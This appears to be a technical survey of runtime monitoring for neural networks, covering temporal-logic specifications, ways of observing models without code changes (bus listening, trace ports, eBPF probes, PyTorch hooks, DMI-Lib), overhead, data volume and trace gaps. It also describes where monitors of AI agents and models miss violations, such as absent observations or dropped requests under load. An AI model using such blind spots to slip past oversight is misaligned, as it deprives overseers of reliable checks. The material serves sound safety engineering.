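# Runtime monitoring of neural networks against temporal specifications without code instrumentation

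## What it means to monitor a running neural network

Runtime monitoring means checking, while a system runs, whether its behaviour obeys a stated property. A separate program or device, the *monitor*, reads observations of the system and reports whether the property holds so far. Engineers first applied the technique to ordinary software, usually by inserting extra instructions into a program so that it would report its own events. An external monitor leaves the code unchanged and works from whatever it can read from outside the system. Neural networks are natural candidates for monitoring because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training, so little of it can be predicted from the source code. The properties of interest here unfold over time, such as a requirement that one event follow another within a deadline or that a condition persist until something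 ends it.

### What a network computes, and what counts as a run

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, built from simpler functions applied in order. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) writes it as $f = f^L \circ \cdots \circ f^2 \circ f^1$, where each $f^l$ is a *layer* that computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. One common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*, a word also used for the vector of these results across a layer. The last layer produces the *output*. A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which exponentiates the final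 numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that they are positive and add up to one. Engineers commonly read the largest as the network's confidence in its answer.

A single computation of this kind starts with an input and ends with an output. A system that performs such computations one after another produces a *run*. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a run as a possibly infinite sequence of a system's states or actions, of which an observer only ever has a finite beginning. The *trace* is the time-ordered sequence of observations that the monitor receives from one run, and it usually contains much less information than the run. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for robots that work from camera images. A sensor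 observes the true state of the world, an encoder network converts the sensor's output into a vector, and only that vector enters the trace.

What counts as a step depends on the system. For an image detector, each frame is a step. For each frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence, and the number of boxes varies between frames. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) monitors a detector that takes one image at a time, with a separate tracker that gives each object an identity across frames.

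A controller in a feedback loop is different because its output helps determine its next input. The network reads the physical state, such as position and speed, and issues a command that moves the machine. It then reads the new state. Since the machine moves continuously, a monitor samples its state at intervals. A language model also takes its own output as input. It generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is added to the text from which the model computes the next. A monitor may work in steps larger than tokens. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), for example, applies temporal monitors to the actions of AI agents, such as sending a report.

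### Testing, proof and intervention

Testing also examines how a system behaves on particular inputs, but the tester chooses those inputs, normally before deployment. Testing can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none, a classic limitation that Leucker and Stolz repeat in their course notes, *Runtime Verification*. With neural networks, choosing the inputs is also difficult. Developers tend to test on a held-back part of the data they collected for training, and the data in use can differ from it in ways nobody planned for. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, cites networks that mark polyps in medical images, whose detection rates dropped significantly when the hospital or the lighting changed. A monitor takes its test cases from deployment, so they are representative by construction. However, test images come with labels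 that a person has checked, while the images from a moving car's camera do not, so the monitor has no correct answers to compare the network's outputs with.

Static verification tries to prove, before deployment, that a property holds for every input or every run. Model checking, the best-known automatic method for finite-state systems, checks whether all the behaviours of a model lie within the set that a specification allows, while a monitor checks only one observed behaviour. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) quantifies the difference for neural controllers. To check a safety condition to precision $c$ over a $d$-dimensional unit cube, a naive method needs about $(L/c)^d$ grid points, where the constant $L$ limits how fast the functions involved can change. Along a single trace, it needs about $L/c$. If $L/c$ is 100 and the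 state has six dimensions, the cube needs a trillion points and the trace needs a hundred. A longer trace needs more points, but the number does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

Unlike a proof, a check of one trace does not cover runs that have not happened yet. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes this as giving up completeness in exchange for applicability. Henzinger and colleagues recover a little of that completeness with a monitor that computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a short horizon, then verifies the safety condition over that region only. A positive result therefore also covers the near future, provided that the region does contain the motion and that each calculation finishes before the next sample arrives.

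Enforcement changes what the system does, by blocking an action or substituting a safe command. It is separate from monitoring, though engineers often attach it to a monitor. Runtime verification, as Leucker and Schallhart define it, covers only detection. In Henzinger and colleagues' design, the monitor issues a warning, which can trigger a separate fail-safe mechanism. A sound monitor does not by itself make a vehicle safe, because stopping in time also depends on the fail-safe logic and the brakes.

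### From programs to signals to learned components

People monitored programs long before the field was called runtime verification. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, the name came from a 2001 workshop that became a conference in 2010. Early tools, including those that Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu built at NASA's Ames Research Center, checked Java programs against formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events. Software produces discrete events, such as opening a file, that these formulas can refer to directly. Physical systems produce such events less readily, and in 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published a temporal logic whose basic statements are about real-valued signals such as speed or voltage.

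Two methods for neural networks followed in 2018. A group led by Adel Dokhanchi published a temporal logic for object detectors that can relate one frame to another but covers only the detector's outputs. Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Hirotoshi Yasuoka built a monitor that reads activations inside the network. It records which neurons of a layer are on or off for each training example, then checks each new input independently of earlier ones and flags it if its pattern is not in that record.

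### A pedestrian, a threshold and three frames

Part of the reason for relating frames to one another is practical. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual frame-by-frame scores are inadequate for judging a detector inside a vehicle. They discuss the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian. By their account, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the perception software did not settle on one object class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. They also show a milder case from a public driving dataset, where a detector classes the same road user as a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that detectors frequently lose an object from one frame to the next. Their tool checks, among other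 things, that an object with confidence above 0.8 and well inside the image was also present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.

A simpler rule will serve as the running example. A car has a pedestrian detector, and its specification is: *whenever a pedestrian is detected with confidence of at least 0.8, a braking request follows within three frames.* The request must come in one of the three frames after the detection; a request in the same frame does not count. Cheng and colleagues call ten frames a second a realistic rate for autonomous driving. At that rate, the deadline is 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres.

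Here are two short runs, invented for the purpose.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian confidence (both runs) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Braking request, run A | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Braking request, run B | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The confident detection comes in frame 2, so the deadline is frame 5. Run A meets it, but run B misses it by one frame. Run B contains the same frames as run A, with the last two exchanged, so any check that examines each frame by itself returns the same six answers for both runs, only in a different order. Such a check cannot treat frame 2 as a violation, because the car still has three frames to respond. Frame 5 of run B, where the violation becomes certain, looks harmless by itself because it has a doubtful detection and no braking, just like frames 3 and 4.

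The monitor needs memory, but in this case it only has to store one number, the count of frames since the oldest confident detection not yet followed by a braking request. A request clears the count, and a confident detection in the same frame as the request starts a new one. If the count reaches three without a request, the run has broken the rule.

The agent experiments in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* show the same limitation in another setting. One monitor receives only the destination and text of a report that an agent is about to send. It misses reports whose approval is absent or out of date, because approval is recorded in the history, which this monitor does not receive. The temporal monitor misses forbidden strings in the text because its observations do not include the text.

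### The three parts of a monitor

Every monitor of this kind has a source of observations, a *labelling function* and an evaluator. In the example, the observations are the detector's list of boxes and the braking signal from the car's control software, and the two must be aligned in time. The labelling function turns each pair into truth values for two basic statements, or *atomic propositions*: "the detector reports a pedestrian with confidence of at least 0.8" and "there is a braking request". The evaluator uses only those truth values to keep the count and produce the verdict.

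The evaluator is the best understood of the three and often needs the least computation. For the frame-to-frame consistency rule above, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured an average of 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and about half a millisecond with ten, well within the 100 milliseconds available per frame at ten frames a second. Computation time climbs steeply for rules that compare many objects with one another.

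Neural networks cause most of their problems for monitoring at the labelling step. In the running example, this step compares a number with 0.8. The resulting label is exact about what the detector reported but may be wrong about what is on the road. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified around 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a confidence between 0.95 and 1, so all of these would have passed a threshold of 0.8.

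Other propositions do not appear in the output at all. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an engineer must add a classifier or a hand-made feature extractor to label a frame with "the gripper is holding the object", and that this component introduces its own errors and may need extending whenever the specification adds a new concept, such as dropping. In the pedestrian-crossing benchmark in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026), the monitor has to infer the safety-relevant quantities from images, so it contains a learned model, as does the system it monitors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, treats a monitor's validity as dependent on the representations that turn physical and neural states into symbolic events. Even a provably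 correct evaluator can give the wrong answer about the road if the labels it receives are wrong.

### What one run can and cannot show

If the labels are right, the violation in run B is final at frame 5, because nothing that happens later can put a braking request into frames 3 to 5. The monitor cannot conclude that run A satisfies the rule, because the rule also applies to confident detections still to come. It can only output "undecided" as long as the car keeps driving. Other properties can be confirmed by a finite run but not refuted by one. For example, "the car eventually stops" becomes certain the moment the car stops, but no finite stretch of driving can rule out a later stop.

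Knowledge of the system can sometimes settle a question that the trace leaves open. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a system in which exactly one of two events, an error or a harmless signal, must occur, and only once. A monitor given this information can declare the run permanently error-free once the harmless signal arrives. Such a model of the system is rarely available for a trained network in open traffic, and without one the verdict covers only the observed run. Many hours without a violation are encouraging, but extending that result to other roads or weather requires a statistical argument with its own assumptions.

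The more awkward limit is that a monitor cannot detect errors that leave the trace unchanged. Bollig also describes a system in which an error may occur without changing anything the observer can read, so no monitor can distinguish the faulty run from a faultless one. The pedestrian rule has the same weakness. If the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no confident detection and therefore no deadline, so the run complies with the rule even if there is a collision. An empty street would produce the same trace. A better formula over the same observations would not help. The monitor would need other observations that differ between the two cases, from a second sensor or perhaps from inside the network.

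## Observing a network without changing its code

In many systems where a failure would be serious, engineers cannot add reporting instructions to the software. Rozier (2017), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*, gives the example of commercial aircraft autopilots. Flight certification procedures rule out changes to some of them, and others are closed-source, under export control or classified, so a monitor has to work from external observations. Neural networks add another difficulty because the values of interest may never leave the chip that computes them.

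### Four questions to ask of any method

Developers call a method "non-intrusive" for different reasons. Some mean that they did not edit any source code, others that the system runs exactly as it would alone. Four questions keep these claims apart:

- Does the method change the source code?
- Does it change the binary, the compiled program that the processor executes?
- Does it change the computation graph, meaning the operations that the network performs and the way results pass between them?
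- Does it change the timing of the run or the numbers that the network computes?

Changing the source code or the binary is code instrumentation. Changes to the computation graph are a separate question, because software frameworks hold the graph in memory as a data structure, and a program can add an operation to it after the model has loaded without editing any file. A method that leaves the graph unchanged can still slow the network down.

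The answers also depend on which code is meant. A deployed language model relies on the code that defines the model, the framework that code is written in, the serving engine that groups and schedules requests, and the operating system. A method can leave the serving engine unchanged and still require an edit to the model's code.

### Messages on a bus

The least invasive method is to read messages that the system already sends. The components of a car or an aircraft often communicate over a shared bus, and a device on the bus can receive messages without sending any. An object detector may publish its bounding boxes on the bus. Sánchez and colleagues describe such a passive monitor for ground vehicles, where engineers cannot see inside many of the components. As long as the monitor only receives messages, the answer to all four questions is no.

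R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitoring system for aerospace vehicles. Sánchez and colleagues describe a version for unmanned aircraft that reads sensor values from the system bus and runs on the aircraft's existing field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Because the monitor has its own circuits, it takes no processor time from the flight software.

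In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu connected R2U2 to a network that steers a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. For each camera image, the network outputs the distance from the centre line and the heading error. R2U2 reads both outputs in parallel with the controller, along with signals such as wheel speed, steering angle and image brightness. It typically runs at 1 or 10 hertz. One rule raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds. Another allows outputs to leave the permitted range for less than two seconds. After a serious violation, a switch can replace the network with a simpler fallback or stop the aircraft.

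Such rules need thresholds, which He and colleagues obtain before deployment with SYSAI, a statistical tool. SYSAI runs the simulator repeatedly, fits a model to the results and uses it to choose the next run, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Almost no runs succeeded when the limit on distance from the centre line was 30 feet, and about half succeeded when it was 40 feet. The success rate at 40 feet was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images from earlier in the day were darker than the training images, and afternoon images included the aircraft's own shadow.

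SYSAI can also partly compensate for having no access to the network's interior. To represent dirt on the camera lens, He and colleagues used a black square and mapped the parts of the image where it could make the taxiing system fail. The sensitive areas lay near the horizon and close to the front wheel. During operation, a conventional algorithm locates any obstruction, the monitor compares its position with the map, and temporal rules discard brief obstructions. These checks avoid shutting the network down for every speck of dirt. The monitor does not use the network's activations, although the proposed architecture allows internal values as inputs.

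A bus monitor can read only what some component publishes, and a monitor on separate hardware has the same limit. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2019), in *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, compile specifications into circuits for an FPGA. Their monitor accepts data from any source and used less than 2 watts in case studies on avionics and network traffic. If a property concerns activations, another component still has to send them to the monitor.

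### Processor trace ports

Many processors have a trace port for debugging. Wahab, Cotret and colleagues (2018), in *A novel lightweight hardware-assisted static instrumentation approach for ARM SoC*, used CoreSight, the tracing hardware on ARM chips. As a program runs, dedicated circuits send out packets that record changes in control flow, such as a jump to another function. A decoder on an FPGA then reconstructs the path the processor took through the program. This tracing does not slow the program.

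A control-flow trace contains little information about activations. In a dense network, which uses all its weights for every input, the processor performs largely the same multiplications for a picture of a pedestrian as for an empty street. The numbers being multiplied differ, but this trace does not contain them. To send a data value through the trace port, Wahab and colleagues added a system call to the Linux kernel and a line to the program at each point of interest. Each value took 30 microseconds. They reduced this to 0.014 microseconds by putting the extra instructions into a system call that the program already made. Both versions change the kernel's source code, and the first also changes the program's.

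The volume of trace data is a further obstacle. According to Sánchez and colleagues, software usually processes this data several orders of magnitude more slowly than the port emits it, so long observation needs hardware that checks the trace as it arrives. In *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026), Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues designed a checker that would sit on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because the connection between a processor and an FPGA has limited bandwidth. Earlier FPGA monitors stayed within that limit by checking only bus transactions, which are at least ten times rarer than changes in the processor's registers but require coarser time steps in the specification. The new checker handles formulas with up to 16 atomic propositions at 1.25 gigahertz and occupies 0.55 square millimetres.

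The inputs to this checker are already true or false. For a neural network, another component would first have to turn thousands of activations into those truth values, which takes much longer than a clock cycle. Large networks also tend to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a trace port on the main processor does not cover a GPU's memory.

### Probes on library functions

Linux can observe a program's calls to its own functions using eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs in a protected environment inside the kernel. eBPF can start one of these programs whenever an application enters or leaves a chosen function. In *ProfInfer*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026) applied eBPF to llama.cpp, a widely used engine for running language models, on small single-board computers.

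The tool ProfInfer attaches probes to the functions that llama.cpp calls for each token, each computation graph and each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. When llama.cpp starts an operation, the probe records the time, the thread and the processor core. It then follows a pointer in the function's arguments to a description of the operation and reads the operation's name and type, and the sizes and memory addresses of the input and output *tensors* (arrays of numbers). It can also read hardware counters, such as those for memory accesses.

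ProfInfer records that a layer multiplied two matrices, the sizes of the matrices, and how long the multiplication took, but not the values in the product. It makes one exception for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and selects a few of them for each token. A probe reads the identity numbers of the selected experts from memory, for example those of 4 out of 60 experts in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Zou and colleagues use these numbers to explain delays when the device has to load an expert from storage. One could also write a temporal property about them, since they record choices that the network made.

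The same mechanism could in principle copy activations when llama.cpp runs on the CPU, but this would involve far more data than a few expert numbers, so ProfInfer's measured overhead would not apply. The method is weaker on a GPU. With one type of GPU, llama.cpp queues operations for the GPU to execute later, so the result may not exist yet when the function call ends. Zou and colleagues had to switch on the engine's built-in profiler to get timings on that type of GPU.

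ProfInfer requires no source code changes or recompilation, and it leaves the binary on disk unchanged. Linux implements its probes by placing breakpoint instructions in the program's memory, so the running copy differs slightly from the file, but the graph and the computed numbers stay the same. The probes slowed reply generation by 1.7 to 4%, depending on the options, and by 0.1% when placed only on tokens and graphs. They did not slow prompt processing.

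### Callbacks in PyTorch

PyTorch, a framework used to write many modern language models, gives access to a network's activations. It represents the network as nested modules, such as a layer and the attention block inside it. A program can register a *forward hook*, a function that PyTorch calls with a module's input and output each time that module finishes. The hook can be in a separate file, so the model's source code doesn't have to change.

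Hooks work only at module boundaries, so they cannot read an intermediate result that a module computes and uses internally. They are also slow. A GPU works fastest when the engine records a long sequence of operations in advance and the GPU replays it without waiting for the main processor. A hook interrupts this sequence because it is Python code that runs on the main processor. If the hook then copies the activations to main memory, the GPU may also have to wait for the copy.

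Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the combined effect on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. With forward hooks, the model took 114% longer to process a batch of prompts and 117% longer to generate a token for each. They also tested the built-in option in a popular Hugging Face library, which returns a fixed set of internal values. This option barely disturbs the computation, but copying the values blocks the next step. The option increased prompt processing time by 106% and generation time by 11%.

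Add-ons for specific serving engines also slowed inference. Even at one request per second, a plug-in for the vLLM engine raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. The debugging interface of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine roughly doubled the time per token at low request rates.

### DMI-Lib and observation points in the graph

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib to avoid these delays, and their method is difficult to classify. It observes a model through HookPoints, which are small modules that return their input unchanged. A developer can place a HookPoint anywhere in the model's computation, including between two steps inside a larger module. Adding one takes two lines in the model's definition, one to create it and one to pass a value through it.

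When the GPU reaches an observation point, it copies the value into a *ring buffer* in its own memory and continues with the network. A ring buffer is a fixed block of memory that the writer fills in a circle, reusing space as the reader empties it. The GPU also writes a short note giving the copy's position and length, and the main processor checks continuously for these notes. A separate thread collects finished entries and transfers them in batches to main memory while the GPU keeps working. The software then adds the details a monitor needs, such as the request, the token positions and the observation point. Because the copy is an ordinary GPU operation, the engine can include it in its recorded sequence.

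DMI-Lib leaves the serving engine's own code unchanged but instruments the model. For vLLM, it extends one of the engine's classes and installs the observation points when the model loads. The model's graph gains new operations, and the two lines added to the model's definition are a source change on any strict reading. Yu and colleagues themselves call a HookPoint an instrumentation primitive. An operator who wants to avoid maintaining a private version of vLLM may accept this, but an authority that has certified a particular graph would have to examine the new one.

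Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU, using three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and seven observation points per layer. DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8% to the time for a set of 500 requests, while PyTorch hooks added 34.0 to 59.8%. In a live-serving test, DMI-Lib read every layer's output and added less than 10% to the time per token at rates up to 16 requests per second. The developers made these measurements themselves, but the gap between DMI-Lib and PyTorch hooks is large enough that details of the test are unlikely to change which one adds less time.

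The low overhead comes with a delay. Activations reach main memory after the GPU has continued computing, so the monitor's verdict about one token may arrive after the model has generated others. If a large model runs on several GPUs, each one records its own part of the data with a tag, and other software has to join the parts before a labelling function can use them.

### When observation changes the run

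Slowing a network down can make it violate a timed property that it would otherwise satisfy. Suppose the pedestrian detector from the running example needs 80 milliseconds per frame and receives a frame every 100 milliseconds. With the 47% average overhead of PyTorch hooks in the seven-point test, the detector would need 118 milliseconds per frame and fall further behind with each one. With DMI-Lib's average of 3.6%, it would need 83 milliseconds and keep up. These overheads were measured on language models, so the overhead for a detector could be quite different.

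Observation can also change the values a network computes. Language models often store values in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The smallest bf16 number above 1 is about 1.008. For speed, a compiler can *fuse* several operations, so that the GPU runs them together and keeps the intermediate results in a more precise 32-bit format. An observation point between two fused operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory in bf16. The next operation then uses the rounded value, such as 1 instead of 1.003.

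Yu and colleagues tested whether individual observation points changed the output of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In bf16, the only points that did were on the *queries* and *keys*, the vectors that attention compares to set how much each token draws on the others. Points on the attention block's other accessible values, the feed-forward part of the layer and the final scores left the output identical to the last bit. In 32-bit precision, none of the accessible points changed the output.

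The differences are small, but each token a language model generates becomes part of its input. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the monitored and unmonitored texts may diverge from then on. A verdict on the monitored run is then weak evidence about what the model would have written without the monitor. The simplest solution is to use the same observation points in testing and in service, so that the tested model is also the deployed one. Disabling points after testing could bring the difference back, because DMI-Lib removes a disabled point's copying operation from the graph.

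Fusion hides some values from observation points. Attention scores each pair of tokens by comparing one token's query with the other's key. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention calculate these scores in small blocks on the chip, use each block immediately and never write the full matrix to memory, so an observation point has nothing to copy. To read the scores, a developer has to modify the attention routine or switch to a slower "eager" implementation that stores the matrix.

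The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Source or binary changed? | Graph changed? | Timing or result changed? | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus monitor | No | No | No, if it only listens | Published inputs and outputs |
| Processor trace port | No for control flow, yes for data values | No | No for control flow | Path through the program |
| eBPF probes (ProfInfer) | Not on disk, but a breakpoint in memory | No | Generation 0.1 to 4% slower | Names, sizes and timings of operations; selected experts |
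| PyTorch forward hooks | No | No new network operations, but hooks interrupt the recorded sequence | 34.0 to 59.8% slower with seven per layer | Inputs and outputs of modules |
| DMI-Lib | Engine no, model yes | Yes | 0.4 to 6.8% slower with seven per layer; rounding at queries and keys | Most intermediate values |

### How much data the activations produce

The amount of data sets a limit that no choice of method can remove. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the DMI-Lib tests, has 32 layers, and each layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, this gives

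$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

If the GPU processes 10,000 tokens a second across many requests, the layer outputs total about 2.6 gigabytes a second, or 9.4 terabytes an hour.

These data have to travel from the GPU to main memory. The H100 uses a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link with a nominal capacity of about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. The layer outputs would use about 4% of that capacity. Seven vectors of this width per layer would need about 18 gigabytes a second, or more than a quarter of it, although real observation points differ in width.

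Full attention matrices are much larger for long prompts. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads, which calculate separate sets of scores. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, each head produces an $n \times n$ matrix. The ratio of attention data to layer outputs is therefore

$$\frac{32 \times 32 \times n^2 \times 2}{32 \times n \times 4{,}096 \times 2} = \frac{n}{128}.$$

For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the attention matrices contain 8.6 gigabytes of data, 16 times as much as the layer outputs (0.54 gigabytes). At 10,000 prompt tokens a second, transferring the matrices would require 42 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. At the same token rate, prompts of 4,096 tokens would require 84 gigabytes a second, which exceeds the capacity of the link.

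Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded DMI-Lib with a test that only processed prompts, which is when a model produces activations fastest. A small set of observation points added 12.9 to 31.6% to the running time. Turning on all 325 points, including the attention matrices, added 575 to 726%, and PyTorch hooks added 807%. A larger ring buffer only postponed the slowdown, because it can absorb a short burst without speeding up the link.

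A monitor rarely needs so much data. The output of a single layer is 8,192 bytes per token, or 82 megabytes a second at the same rate. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, could also run on the GPU and send only its result. One two-byte number per layer would be 64 bytes per token. This saves bandwidth but changes the computation further, because it puts part of the labelling function into the network's graph.

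### Gaps in the trace

When activations arrive faster than the link can carry them, the software has to delay the network or discard data. DMI-Lib can do either. By default, it delays the network until the buffer has room, which keeps the trace complete. It can instead stop observing some requests, starting with the newest or with those that do not match a pattern the user has chosen. In an overload test, this reduced the added time from 692% to 56%. ProfInfer can switch off probes when the model generates text more slowly than the user requires, for instance below five tokens a second.

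Randomly missing observations do little harm to an average, but a single one can reverse a temporal verdict. In the pedestrian example, after the confident detection in frame 2, run A brakes just in time in frame 5 and run B brakes one frame too late. Here is what can happen if one frame is missing:

- Run A loses frame 5. If the monitor treats the missing request as no request, it reports a violation that did not happen.
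- Run B loses frame 2. The monitor receives no confident detection, starts no count and misses the violation.
- Run B loses frame 4, and the monitor counts only the frames it receives. Frames 3, 5 and 6 then pass for the three frames after the detection, so the late request appears to be on time.

A monitor that fills gaps with the last known value can still report false violations. Baumeister and colleagues' specification language has an operator for filling gaps this way, which they use for a drone's altitude. Altitude changes gradually, but a braking request may last only one frame. If run A loses frame 5, which contained the request, the monitor repeats "no request" from frame 4 and reports a false violation.

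A safer monitor marks the missing frame as unknown and reports a violation only if every possible content of the gap would lead to one. If run A loses frame 5, the monitor can never determine whether the car met that deadline. Losing frame 3 or frame 4 does not affect the verdict, because the request in frame 5 is in time for the detection in frame 2 and for any detection that the missing frame might have contained.

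Rozier proposes a scoring system for monitoring tools that strongly favours such caution. A tool gets ten points for a correct verdict, one for "I don't know" and none for no answer. A tool that gives a wrong verdict is disqualified or loses a very large number of points, because a false alarm can disrupt a system that was working properly.

The monitor must detect a gap before it can mark it as unknown. ProfInfer can pass its events through a ring buffer, which may lose some without reporting it, or through another type of buffer that makes losses visible but slows generation slightly more. Frame numbers and timestamps also expose gaps. Sometimes a count is enough, though it doesn't show which messages are missing. In an example by Baumeister and colleagues, a satellite positioning receiver should report at least five times a second, and the monitor raises an alarm if fewer than ten reports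 arrive within two seconds.

A low sampling rate leaves gaps at regular intervals. At 1 hertz, R2U2 would receive only one in ten frames from a detector that runs at ten frames a second, too few to check a three-frame deadline. Rozier notes that different sampling rates can lead to different verdicts on the same recording.

DMI-Lib drops requests rather than scattered values, which suits temporal monitoring better because the remaining requests can keep complete traces. However, it decides what to drop before every step, so a request may lose only part of its trace if the load changes while the model is answering it. The losses also cluster in busy periods, so if violations are more frequent under heavy load, for example because responses come late, the remaining traces will make the system look more reliable than it is.

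## Temporal specifications and verdicts on unfinished runs

Once the labelling function has turned observations into true and false statements, the evaluator's task is the same for a neural network as for a traffic light. Computer scientists have exact results for this discrete case, covering which verdicts are possible and how much computation they require. Those results are the standard for judging monitors whose observations don't reduce cleanly to true or false statements.

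### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of steps, and its grammar is short:

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \lor \varphi \mid \mathbf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$$

Here $p$ is any atomic proposition, $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". "And" ($\land$) and "implies" ($\rightarrow$) are abbreviations built from these two. $\mathbf{X}$ (next) and $\mathbf{U}$ (until) are the basic temporal operators, and the other future operators in the table below are abbreviations too. Past-time LTL uses mirror-image operators that refer to earlier steps.

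| Operator | True at step $i$ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$ | The car brakes in the next frame |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds at some step $k \ge i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $k-1$ | The detection persists until the pedestrian leaves |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or some later step | The car stops at some point |
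| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and every later step | The speed stays below the limit |
| $\mathbf{Y}\,\varphi$ (previous) | there is a step $i-1$, and $\varphi$ holds there | The car braked in the previous frame |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ (since) | $\psi$ holds at some step $k \le i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $k+1$ to $i$ | The brakes have been on since the detection |
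| $\mathbf{O}\,\varphi$ (once) | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or some earlier step | The driver has confirmed the route |
| $\mathbf{H}\,\varphi$ (historically) | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and every earlier step | The camera has worked from the start |

The until operator requires its second part to become true eventually. If a pedestrian might stand in view forever, the rule needs the *weak until*, which is also satisfied if the first part stays true forever.

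Let $d$ stand for a pedestrian detection with confidence of at least 0.8, and $b$ for a braking request. The running example then becomes

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,\big(d \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(b \lor \mathbf{X}(b \lor \mathbf{X}\,b))\big).$$

Each further $\mathbf{X}$ moves one frame ahead, which gives the three frames in which a request counts.

### Verdicts from a finite beginning

The definitions above apply to infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the finite part of the run observed so far. Bartocci and colleagues describe one solution, which is to evaluate the formula as if the run had just ended. An "always" property that has not been violated then counts as true, and an "eventually" property that has not been satisfied counts as false. This suits runs that do end, such as a single pass through a network's layers. For a car that is still driving, it would make "the car eventually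 stops" false until the car stopped.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts instead. For a finite trace $u$,

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } u\sigma \models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if } u\sigma \not\models \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

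A "satisfied" or "violated" verdict is therefore final, and it comes at the earliest possible step, sometimes before the failure occurs. Suppose one rule requires braking in the frame after a detection, and another forbids braking in the frame after an overheating warning. If a detection and a warning arrive in the same frame, the next frame cannot satisfy both rules, so a violation is already certain.

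The verdicts on a formula's parts do not always determine the verdict on the whole formula. Before a run begins, "eventually $a$" and "eventually not $a$" are both undecided, but joining them by "or" gives a formula that is already satisfied, because the first step must make one of them true. "Eventually $b$" and "eventually not $c$" are also both undecided, but joining them by "or" leaves the result undecided. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, instead assign each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false, and build the meaning of a compound formula by combining these sets. They prove that this gives exactly the three-valued verdicts above, and they checked their proofs with a proof assistant.

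### Compiling a formula into an automaton

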